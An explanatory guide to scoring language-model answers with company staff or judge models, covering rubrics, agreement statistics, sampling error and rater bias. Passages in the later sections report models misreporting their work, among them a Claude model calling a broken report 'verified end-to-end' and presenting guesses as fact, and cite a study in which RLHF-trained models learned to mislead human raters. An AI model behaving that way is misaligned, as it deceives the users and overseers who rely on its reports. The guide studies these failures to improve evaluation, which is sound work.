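# Scoring language models with a company's own staff or with judge models

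## Two ways to score open-ended answers

Companies that build or deploy language models need to know how good the models' answers are to choose between models and catch faults before customers do. A few lines of code can check answers that have one correct form, but some answers are open-ended. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guidance document titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It defines open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, typically because objective grading criteria are hard to write down.

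A company has two main ways to score the quality of open-ended answers. Its own staff can read and score them, or a second language model can. The methods differ in cost and speed and fail in different ways, and a company can use one to check the other.

### A support assistant at a bank

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for "Where is my card?" enquiries at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. The assistant looks up the tracking data, compares the delivery status with the expected timeline and asks questions that depend on the type of address, such as a flat with a concierge or a post office box. If this doesn't resolve the enquiry, it offers a replacement card.

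The simplest automatic test would be string matching, in which code compares the reply with a stored correct answer, but shared wording is a poor measure of correctness. Suppose a customer's card is late, the courier expects to deliver it on Friday, and the stored answer is "It should reach you on Friday." An apology that gives the same date and offers a replacement if the card fails to arrive is also a good reply, though it shares few words with the stored answer. "It should reach you on Thursday" is wrong but differs from the stored answer by only one word.

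Older language metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count overlapping words and phrases instead of requiring an exact match. They still have the same problem, and Gupta and colleagues note that they correlate weakly with human judgement on open-ended, multi-turn conversations. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) add that such metrics don't explain their grades, which makes the grades harder to trust in expert fields.

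String matching can reject correct answers even when they are short and factual. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models investigate cyberattacks, the correct answer to a question might be the user name "user1", and a model might return the email address that begins with it. The researchers wanted to count that as correct, so they replaced string matching with a judge model. They reviewed 163 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors. They attributed this partly to how easy it is to judge a single short string, but a customer conversation is much harder to judge.

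Code can still score part of a support assistant's work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, sketches a test for a refund request in which code checks that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through and that the amount was no more than 100 dollars. Code cannot judge the test's other three criteria: whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it had looked up. A person or a model has to assess those from the conversation.

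### Who counts as staff

In staff evaluation, people who work for the company that builds or deploys a model score its outputs against set metrics. At a bank, they might be support agents, operations analysts or product managers. They know the company's rules and customers, so they can often tell when a fluent answer describes an outdated policy.

Much of the published research on human scoring uses crowdworkers, members of the public who take small paid tasks through an online platform, rather than a company's own staff. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support their users' independence, had 468 workers on Prolific rate 900 responses, about five times each. The researchers did not treat those ratings as ground truth. In the disagreements they examined between the crowdworkers and the judge model, they tended to side with the judge model, and they suggested that the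 workers may have lacked domain knowledge or spent too little time on each task.

Contracted experts bring specialist knowledge but may know nothing about the company's product. Outside evaluators test a model for a business or government that wants an independent view, and the International Network wrote its guidance for them. Neither group counts as staff here. Nubank's case is probably closer to scoring by staff. Three operations analysts who knew the relevant business rules labelled each conversation. They were presumably Nubank employees, although Gupta and colleagues describe the analysts' expertise but not their employer.

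The word "human" can therefore cover quite different standards, sometimes within one experiment. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports a comparison on 522 support cases in which human annotators and a judge model scored the same machine-written summaries. An expert auditor supplied the reference labels, which the researchers treated as correct. Measured against those labels, the judge model did better than the annotators on almost every metric. This is evidence about those annotators, but it does not show that the judge model would have beaten the auditor, whose verdicts were correct by definition.

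### What a judge model is

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Many papers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Dev and colleagues use "autograder" only for models that grade a single answer on a scale, while the International Network treats it as a synonym for "judge model".

Most judge models are prompted judges, which are general-purpose models instructed to score outputs. The instructions contain a rubric, the written criteria for scoring an output, followed by the conversation to be judged. Nubank's judge for address collection, for example, receives the whole conversation and returns a pass or fail with a short written reason. The company can change what the judge measures by editing the instructions.

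A specialised judge is a model trained specifically for judging. The Prometheus family consists of open models trained to score text against rubrics, and Llama Guard 3 is trained to detect undesired content. Training for one kind of judgement can make a model less adaptable. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) finds that several specialised judges adapted less well to custom criteria, such as harm to a brand, than a prompted general model of similar size, Qwen2.5 7B. Three of the specialised judges could detect only undesired content, so they could not judge truthfulness. General-purpose judges are also more common in healthcare studies. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counts them in 43 of 49 studies and medically specialised judges in six.

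Scoring with judge models took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published the first systematic study of it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The study used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while the raters agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures dropped to 66% and 63%.

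### Scoring one answer, comparing two, or ticking items

Staff and judge models can both work in several formats, and the choice affects what the resulting number means.

In pointwise scoring, the rater scores each output on its own, for example from 1 to 5 or as a pass or fail. A company can then report that 75% of this week's answers passed and compare that with last week. But Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes, and that single scores may miss small differences between two answers.

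In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same question and chooses the better one or declares a tie. This suits a choice between two versions of an assistant. Comparing more versions takes much more work, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of versions. Ten versions make 45 pairs. A pairwise comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is good. Both replies about the late card could give the wrong date, and one could still win. Dev and colleagues chose pointwise scoring for their own study partly because many real tasks produce only one answer.

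Either format can include a reference answer. For mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues gave the judge a worked solution and found that this sharply reduced its grading errors.

A rubric can also break quality into items that the rater marks pass or fail separately. The summarisation study used three: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, captured what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. Dev and colleagues tested a version in which the judge model marks each required element as present or absent in a separate call and code adds up the marks. This gave no consistent advantage over a single rubric in one call, so they recommend considering it mainly for smaller models or long lists of criteria.

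A good pass-or-fail item specifies in detail what counts as a pass. Nubank's criterion for address collection applies only when the company has to send a replacement card somewhere new. The assistant passes if it asked for the street and number, city, state and postal code, plus at least one further detail such as a flat number or a landmark. A vague request for the "complete address" fails. If the customer confirms the address already on file, the assistant passes without asking for more. Anthropic sensibly suggests making each task specific enough that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict.

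### Anthropic's comparison of graders

The January 2026 guide sorts graders into three types and lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. It covers AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps, but most of the comparison also applies to plain answers.

| Grader | Examples | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-based | String matches, software tests, checks on the final state of a database | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug | Brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form; little nuance; limited use on subjective tasks |
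| Model-based | Rubric scoring, pairwise comparison, several judges voting | Flexible and scalable; captures nuance; handles open-ended tasks and free-form text | Verdicts can vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against human graders |
| Human | Expert review, crowdsourced ratings, spot checks | "Gold standard" quality; matches the judgement of expert users; can calibrate model-based graders | Expensive and slow; often needs experts in large numbers |

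The guide recommends grading with code where possible, with a judge model where code falls short, and with people sparingly, for validation. As an example of brittle code, it cites a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the model's score rose from 42% to 95%.

An older page of Anthropic's documentation ranked human grading as the most flexible and highest in quality, but advised developers to "Avoid if possible". The newer guide gives people a clearer job, checking the judge models' grading. Its example is Descript, a maker of video-editing software, which moved from manual grading to judge models that apply the product team's criteria and that people periodically calibrate.

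Anthropic sells access to models that can serve as judges, so it has some financial interest in the result of this comparison. The table's bottom row labels both expert reviewers and crowdworkers a "gold standard," but evidence from *HumanAgencyBench* suggests that crowdworkers often don't deserve the label.

### One hundred answers, scored twice

Calibration starts with a set of answers that both staff and the judge model have scored. In an invented example, staff and a judge model each mark the same 100 answers from a support assistant as pass or fail.

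| | Staff pass | Staff fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match, here (70 + 15) / 100, or 85%. The figure is simple to explain but easy to overrate, because a judge that passed everything would still agree with staff on 75 answers. At Nubank, for example, giving the same verdict every time on the address criterion would have been correct for about 78% of the test conversations, while the first hand-written judge prompt was correct for only 69%.

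Cohen's kappa allows for luck. If the verdicts in the table had nothing to do with each other, staff and the judge would both pass an answer 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time and both fail one 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of the time. Chance alone would then produce 65% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement above that level by the most that anyone could achieve above it:

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so these two raters achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Gupta and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of a kappa high enough to give confidence in the labels.

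Neither figure separates the judge's two kinds of mistake. To do that, the company has to treat the staff verdicts as reference labels. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 70 / 75, or 0.93. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 15 / 25, or 0.60. This judge seldom rejects a good answer, but it passes 40% of the bad ones, and a bank would probably care more about that than about the 85% agreement.

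The net detection rate is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here is 0.53. This equals the difference between the share of good answers the judge passes (93%) and the share of bad answers it passes (40%). If the difference were zero, a pass would carry no information about quality.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) show in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, why the gap matters when a company compares two assistants. They call the gap Youden's J, also known as the "net detection rate". If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both assistants, the measured difference in their pass rates will, on average, be the true difference multiplied by J. With the judge in the table, a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 5.3 points. Collot and colleagues caution that the error rates may differ, since a judge may favour outputs from models related to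 it.

They also object to agreement and kappa because both depend on the mix of good and bad answers. Suppose the judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, but the assistant improves until 95% of its answers are good. Agreement rises to about 92% and kappa falls to about 0.38, while the net detection rate stays at 0.53. The problem largely disappears in pairwise comparisons, where the labels are naturally balanced and plain agreement works well enough.

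Kappa is still useful when nobody is sure whose verdict is right, because it treats the two raters alike. Sensitivity and specificity depend on which rater's verdicts are used as the reference labels. With the judge's verdicts as the reference, the same table would give the staff a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.75.

*CXBench* (2026), a test of whether customer-service agents follow required procedures, includes 120 records that an expert reviewed. The judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the expert on 88%. It passed 85% of the compliant records and failed 89% of the others, for a net detection rate of 0.74. Only 70% of the records it passed were compliant, because non-compliant records were much more common and even a low error rate on them produced a fair number of false passes. *CXBench* had used these records during development, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

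Similar averages are weaker evidence than any of these measures. In the invented table, the judge's pass rate is only five points above the staff's, although they disagree on 15 answers, because some of the disagreements cancel out. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports a real case, involving an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. The judge model and the project's human raters scored whether answers stuck to the source documents on a scale from 0 to 2. The judge's average was 1.67 and the raters' was 1.63, but kappa, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.40. For correctness, the judge's scores were higher, averaging 1.44 against the raters' 1.24, and kappa was 0.14.

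## How to run an evaluation with a company's own staff

Staff scores are a useful check on a judge model only if the staff scored carefully and by the same standard. Most of the work needed to ensure this comes before scoring starts. Experiments support some of the usual steps, while others rest on the experience of people who have evaluated many products.

### Start with the decision

The team should first write down what it will do with the result. A bank might decide to replace its support assistant with a new version if the new one's pass rate on late-card enquiries is at least five percentage points higher. That decision rule determines which conversations to sample and roughly how precise the score has to be.

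This step is easy to skip. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, describes interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on language models. One, who worked on case management software, was measuring groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved documents support an answer. She asked her colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if the scores were bad, and nobody answered. Her team had chosen groundedness because it was the measure they "were rejecting the least". When she called a meeting to agree on terms, she found that the designers and product managers had been talking about user experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something quite different.

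### Read outputs and list the failures

Next, someone who knows the customers reads a sample of real conversations and notes what went wrong. *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) gives the most detailed instructions. Husain and Shankar sell a course on the subject, have taught it to more than 700 engineers and product managers, and call their advice "sharp opinions" rather than universal truths.

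In their method, the reader writes a free-form note on each conversation, concentrating on the first failure because an early mistake often causes later ones. The reader then groups the notes into categories and counts them. As a rule of thumb, the reader should cover at least 100 conversations and stop when new ones no longer reveal new kinds of failure. Suppose 100 late-card conversations contain 14 wrong delivery dates, nine repeated requests for an address the customer had already given, and three replies with a cold tone. The bank should probably measure wrong dates first.

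A language model can suggest the groupings, but a person needs to check them. In an example from Husain and Shankar, a model groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although the two need different fixes.

Practitioners disagree about whether to write criteria before the outputs exist. Anthropic recommends building tests for planned features before a model can pass them. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this because nobody can predict how a language model will fail, but make an exception for fixed rules such as never mentioning competitors.

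*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) suggests writing criteria both before and after reading models' answers. In its experiment, five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for answers in nutrition or maths teaching. They wrote one set after reading only the prompt, then revised and added to it after reading answers from three models. The experts put much of their specialist knowledge into the first set. One dietitian, for example, wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar. After reading the answers, the experts wrote more about format and readability, but they also caught mistakes they hadn't anticipated, such as a recommendation of the paleo diet for weight loss. A company could ask its expert for a short list of requirements first, then add the failures the expert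 finds in the answers.

### Turn the failures into a rubric

The team turns each common or serious failure into a metric, phrased as a question about one property of the answer. "Did the reply give the delivery date shown in the tracking system?" is easier to score consistently than "Was the reply accurate?" Some failures don't need a metric yet. If the assistant's instructions never mentioned replacement cards, the team should correct the instructions before measuring how often the assistant offers one.

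The team then chooses between pass or fail and a scale such as 1 to 5. Husain and Shankar favour pass or fail. They argue that raters disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose the middle of the scale to avoid hard decisions, and that a scale needs larger samples to detect a difference. The claim about sample size is doubtful as a general rule, because a scale records more information than two categories and should usually need fewer answers if raters use it consistently. But raters often don't, and a pass rate is much easier to act on than an average of 3.7.

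A scale is attractive mainly because it gives credit for partial success. Anthropic notes that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to process the refund, has done better than one that fails immediately. Several pass-or-fail items can also give partial credit, for example by recording that a reply contained four of the five facts it needed.

If an answer must pass every item to pass overall, many good answers may fail. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports a test in which a judge model applied ten generic checks for faithfulness to a source, and an answer had to pass all ten. Only 41% of the answers that human annotators considered faithful passed, compared with 81% when the judge gave a single free-form verdict. Similarly, if staff wrongly fail 5% of good answers on each of ten items, and these errors are independent, only about 60% of good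 answers pass all ten. It is safer to report the items separately and let only the essential ones decide the overall verdict.

Long rubrics are also hard for raters to apply. Three of the nine developers whom Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied for *Who Validates the Validators?* found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while grading. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who reduced a set of criteria to a few overall impressions. Having raters score one metric across the whole batch before starting the next may help. Similarly, *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites work by Huynh and colleagues in which separate calls for each criterion, added context and representative examples tended to bring judge models closer to human raters, while more complex rubrics had the opposite effect.

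The most useful examples are borderline between a pass and a fail, where raters are likely to disagree. In this invented rubric entry, the courier expects to deliver the card on Friday.

| Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It should reach you by Friday." | Pass | Gives the courier's estimate |
| "It will definitely be there on Friday." | Fail | Turns an estimate into a promise |
| "It should reach you in the next few days." | Fail | Leaves out a date that the assistant had |
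| "It should reach you on Friday," with no tracking record in the file | Cannot judge | The rater has nothing to check the date against |

Staff need an "Unknown" option so that they are less likely to make up a verdict when they lack information. Anthropic recommends this option for judge models for much the same reason.

### Choose the raters

The right rater depends on the metric. A support agent can check a delivery date, but a lawyer should probably decide whether a reply commits the bank to a refund. Experts are not the best raters for every metric. In Szymanski and colleagues' experiment, lay users paid more attention than experts to plain language and layout. Staff who use a product's jargon every day may not notice that a customer wouldn't understand it. A practitioner in van der Maden and colleagues' study, who worked on a voice interface for cars, recalled user tests in which the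 technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted with the result.

For small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend giving one expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator", the final say on quality. This is quick and avoids long arguments. They add that a product may be too broad if a company needs five experts to judge one interaction. With only one rater, though, nobody can tell whether the rater is applying the rubric or a personal standard, which the company would lose when the rater leaves.

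Having several people score every answer takes more staff time, and its value depends on the metric. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that collecting more ratings per item can be an efficient way to reach statistical significance. But its data include ratings of toxic language, on which people reasonably disagree. When raters check a fact such as a delivery date, a second rater mostly catches slips, and the time is usually better spent scoring new answers. For most companies, a sensible compromise is to make one expert responsible for the rubric and have a second person score part of the sample. Neither should have built the assistant, because its developers have a stake in the score.

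### Draw a random sample

Staff should score a random sample of the conversations the decision is about. Complaints, unusually long conversations and thumbs-down ratings are good places to look for failures, but a pass rate based on them would be much too low.

If a rare type of enquiry matters, the team can sample it more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 10% of enquiries are about post office boxes, but 50 of the 200 sampled answers are. If 60% of those 50 answers pass and 80% of the other 150 do, the raw pass rate is 75%. Weighting each group by its true share of enquiries gives 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 80% = 78%.

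Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty that comes from scoring a sample instead of every conversation. For a pass rate p and n independently sampled answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With 200 answers and a 75% pass rate:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) = 0.06

The estimated pass rate is 75%, give or take six percentage points. If the team repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true pass rate. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

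| Answers scored | 95% margin at a 75% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12 points |
| 100 | 8.5 points |
| 200 | 6 points |
| 400 | 4.2 points |
| 800 | 3 points |

The margin of error covers only the variation due to random sampling. If the raters misread the rubric, scoring 800 answers will narrow the margin without correcting their mistake.

The formula also understates the uncertainty in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that with 100 answers its 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian alternative. The formula fails badly when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail. If all 20 answers in a sample pass, it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.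 For 150 passes out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 68.6% to 80.5%, which is close to the simpler formula's range.

Both the formula and the Wilson interval assume that the answers are independent. Ten replies from one conversation are not independent, because a misunderstanding at the start may spoil them all. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Scoring each conversation as a whole, or only one reply from each, mostly avoids the problem.

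Comparing two versions takes more answers than many teams expect. If both versions pass about 75% of the time and each answers a different set of 200 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 8.5 points. Giving both the same 200 questions narrows the margin because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, it drops to six points, which is still too wide for the bank's five-point rule. To have an 80% chance of telling a true five-point lead from no lead, the bank would need roughly 590 questions, each with two answers to score.

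*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that many published comparisons based on human preferences are too small to reliably detect the improvements being tested. It argues that nobody should treat such a result as reliable evidence, in either direction, without a pilot or a calculation showing that the sample was large enough. A small sample can be enough early on, when the effects are large. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a great start for a new agent.

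A company that cannot score 590 questions should plan a less ambitious evaluation before scoring starts. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, sets the budget for human scoring first and then cuts the number of items to fit. It allows an hour for every 25 judgements. At that rate, the bank's comparison would take about 47 hours, not counting any double scoring.

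### Score blind, and score some answers twice

Raters should not know which version wrote an answer, since they may expect the new one to be better. The team removes names and version numbers, mixes both versions' answers into one batch and shuffles the order. Shuffling also means that if raters become stricter during the day, both versions' scores fall about equally. Raters can still recognize a version if its answers have an obvious pattern, such as bullet points in every reply.

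Two people then score a shared portion of the answers without conferring or seeing each other's verdicts. There is no standard size for this portion. In *Qistas*, two people score every response in the tier that relies on human coding, but only 25% and 15% of the responses in two other tiers. The 15% can drop to 10% once agreement is high enough. With a sample of 200, 50 shared answers would be reasonable. If the raters agree on 85% of them, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, but 50 answers will usually expose a badly worded criterion.

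The team should calculate agreement separately for each metric, using Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement, and then read the disagreements. If the raters agree on dates but not on tone, the tone criterion probably needs revising. Poor agreement on every metric suggests that one rater hasn't understood the task.

### Settle disputes and rescore

The two raters can start by discussing each disagreement. They often find that the rubric didn't cover the case, although the more senior or persuasive rater may win the argument without being right. The team should keep the original scores, because agreement after a discussion doesn't measure how clear the rubric was.

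If two raters still disagree after discussion, the company can take a majority vote or ask an expert to decide. A vote needs a third rater and works best when all three are equally well informed. It can go wrong on questions of fact or policy, because two raters who missed a recent policy change will outvote the one who read it. An expert's ruling is better for those questions and gives the company a clear reference label, but any mistake the expert makes then becomes the standard.

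For matters of taste, neither may be appropriate. Another of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees had tested a chatbot with a young Black woman who found it patronising. The developers hadn't noticed this. A vote among them would have discarded the most useful thing they learned, so for a metric like tone it can be better to report the disagreement.

Each ruling should go into the rubric as a rule or an example. *Qistas* records each ruling on its test items as a reusable rule. If a criterion changes, the raters need to rescore every answer on that metric. They should also measure agreement again on answers they haven't discussed, because they already know the agreed verdicts on the old ones.

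### Criteria drift

Some revision of the rubric partway through is unavoidable, even with careful preparation. Shankar and colleagues gave nine industry practitioners a tool for building automatic checks and asked them to evaluate a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers named "criteria drift". Grading requires criteria, but the practitioners had to grade outputs to find out what theirs were.

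The drift took two forms. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most were. One of them also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Two other participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria. They found this very useful, and some of those who hadn't done this wished they had.

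In this small study, each developer had up to 40 minutes with the tool, mostly on a task the researchers had chosen. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the model's output.

Szymanski and colleagues also observed drift in their 20 participants, but they ask whether some of it is overfitting to the answers people happen to see. Before reading any answers, the dietitians each wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions, but afterwards only 0.6. For criteria about visual formatting, the average rose from 0 to 1.4. Experts, lay users and language models all began to base criteria on features already in the answers.

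The change to the proper-noun rule is a little worrying. The participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model. The bank shouldn't relax "gives the correct date" to "usually gives the correct date" just because the assistant gets dates wrong. Keeping the expert's original list makes a lowered standard easier to spot, and every change should come with a reason that would apply to any model.

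In a later study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on the same criteria in two rounds. Without telling them, the team included the same human-written idea in both rounds, a median of 23 days apart. The overall scores for this idea had a consistency of only 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A researcher's rating had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before the team could confidently call it a real change of opinion. The researchers gave originality, clarity and other qualities much the same importance in both rounds, so they seem to have applied similar priorities unevenly.

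Zhang and colleagues also tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in ratings of an idea that was rated in both rounds. That change averaged only 0.44 points and could have been chance, so the correction is uncertain too. Judging a research idea is also much harder than checking a delivery date, so a company should expect more consistent ratings on concrete metrics. A company can still easily use repeated items to check its raters. If a team includes 20 or so old answers in each new round and their scores move, the raters must have changed, because the answers are the same.

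### Why results often fail to lead to a fix

Even a sound score can be hard to act on. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 17 of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap and give two causes.

Some results are too vague to act on. The team that heard the word "patronising" still didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of its questions. Even a precise score can be hard to trace to a cause, since a low one might come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the document search or some combination of these. One interviewee said it is very difficult to improve on a score of 4.6 out of ten if you don't know what caused it. Results can also come too late. Another interviewee described colleagues who learned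 of problems late in development, launched anyway and never went back to fix them.

Based on the teams that coped best and on related work, Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that teams plan the evaluation along with the product, keep a shared record of what they observe and why outputs fail, and change one thing at a time. One interviewee's team began by listing what must never happen and turned the list into requirements. It then tied every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken.

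Raters can record where a failure started as well as their verdict. For example, if the assistant gave the wrong date, they can check whether the tracking system returned the right one. If it did, the model misreported it. Otherwise, the fault is in the lookup. This takes longer per answer but could save an engineer a day of guessing.

The remedies are plausible, but nobody in the study tested them. The researchers relied on what participants said they did. They recruited through professional networks and social media, which probably favoured people who already cared about evaluation.

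### What staff bring that hired raters lack

Staff know things about the product that aren't in the rubric, for example that customers in one city keep receiving their cards late. Husain and Shankar think outsourcing the reading and listing of failures is usually a big mistake, because outsiders lack this knowledge and the company loses the link between seeing a failure and understanding how to fix it.

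An employee with the right permissions can also open the customer's account and confirm that the card was on its way. A hired rater may see only a redacted transcript, which isn't enough to tell a fluent wrong answer from a right one.

Staff can also act on what they find. A support agent who notices that the assistant is quoting an old help page can ask a colleague to correct the page that afternoon, while a contractor can only mark the answer as failed. Anthropic similarly argues for letting product managers, customer success managers and salespeople contribute tests themselves, since they are closest to the users.

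These arguments come from experience and common sense, not from experiments that compared staff with hired raters. They also don't apply to every task. Husain and Shankar accept outside help for mechanical checks, translation and work that requires expertise the company lacks. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to evaluate its systems for medical content.

Staff also have other work to do, and one interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues that internal testers found evaluation "actually quite boring". Husain and Shankar recommend building a simple review tool that shows the conversation and all the relevant records on one screen, with keyboard shortcuts and a progress counter. They say a team can now build one in a few hours with AI coding tools.

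## How staff scores go wrong

A good review tool makes scoring quicker, but staff still make mistakes. Some are ones any human rater could make, and others arise because the raters work for the company whose product they are scoring.

### Confident wording

Raters tend to trust a confident answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo showed this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by having models answer in a more or less assertive tone and asking crowdworkers to mark the errors. The workers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. In their overall preferences, they also gave too little weight to whether an answer was true.

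*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested models trained on human approval, a standard way of making assistants more helpful. Paid raters had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. After the training, raters approved 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers to reading questions and 18 points more of the faulty programs, so their specificity fell by the same amounts.

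A fall like this can look like an improvement in the assistant. Suppose 70% of an assistant's answers are good, and staff pass 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The measured pass rate is 72.5%. A new version is no more accurate but more persuasive, so staff now pass 44% of its bad answers. The pass rate rises to about 80%, and a bank that replaces its assistant after a five-point gain would switch to the new version even though it is no more accurate.

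Both experiments used models that are now old, but newer models still produce confident false statements. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 inside the company. In 41 of them the model presented an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. One employee asked it to rebuild a revenue report. It described the result as "verified end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the employee ran it. The analysis didn't measure how raters score such answers, but a rater who read only that conversation would have had little reason to fail the answer. To catch such errors, raters have to run the code or open the tracking record themselves.

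### Tired raters and unfamiliar subjects

Tired raters probably rely more on tone, because checking a fact takes more effort than noticing that an answer sounds sure. Shuffling the answers spreads this effect across versions but doesn't remove it. A team could compare the pass rates for the first and last 100 answers in a batch of 200, but with a pass rate of about 75%, the margin of error on the difference is 12 points, so only a large change would be visible. A better test is to add known failures, such as 20 replies with deliberately wrong delivery dates. Every one that a rater passes is a miss. The team then leaves these replies out of the pass rate.

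Deadlines can have a similar effect. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 describes staff using the model under time pressure to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic saw no significant risk in this case, but warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Careful raters with plenty of time still miss errors in subjects they don't know. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests in which outside experts and the company's own science fellows tried to use the model for dangerous biological research. The model's plans contained estimates wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their own work. The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misrepresented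 what a real paper had found, an error that only a reader who knows the field can notice.

These observations didn't come from a controlled comparison, and the testers used a version without the usual safeguards, in which the faults may have been more pronounced. They still suggest that a company shouldn't treat a non-expert's pass as evidence that a specialist answer is correct. The "Unknown" option helps only if raters realise that they can't judge the answer.

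### What insiders have at stake

Employees also have reasons to want a particular result. At the bank, a support agent who marks many replies as failures may create work for colleagues or delay a launch that a manager has already announced. Even without pressure, staff who know what the developers intended can read a vague reply charitably. They might accept "your card is on its way to the registered location" when a customer may not know which address that means.

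In a well-documented survey from February 2026, 16 Anthropic employees gave their opinion of Claude Opus 4.6 as a whole. They didn't score individual outputs against a rubric, so this wasn't staff evaluation in the strict sense, and some of the survey's problems don't arise when a rater checks a fact such as a delivery date. But it shows how the wording of a question, the choice of answers and the handling of inconvenient responses can affect a result.

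### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. One threshold at the time was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had automated tests for ruling this out, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them for the results to be useful, so Anthropic relied primarily on the survey to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

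Anthropic asked employees whether three months of improvements to the software and tools around the model would give it a better-than-even chance of being a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

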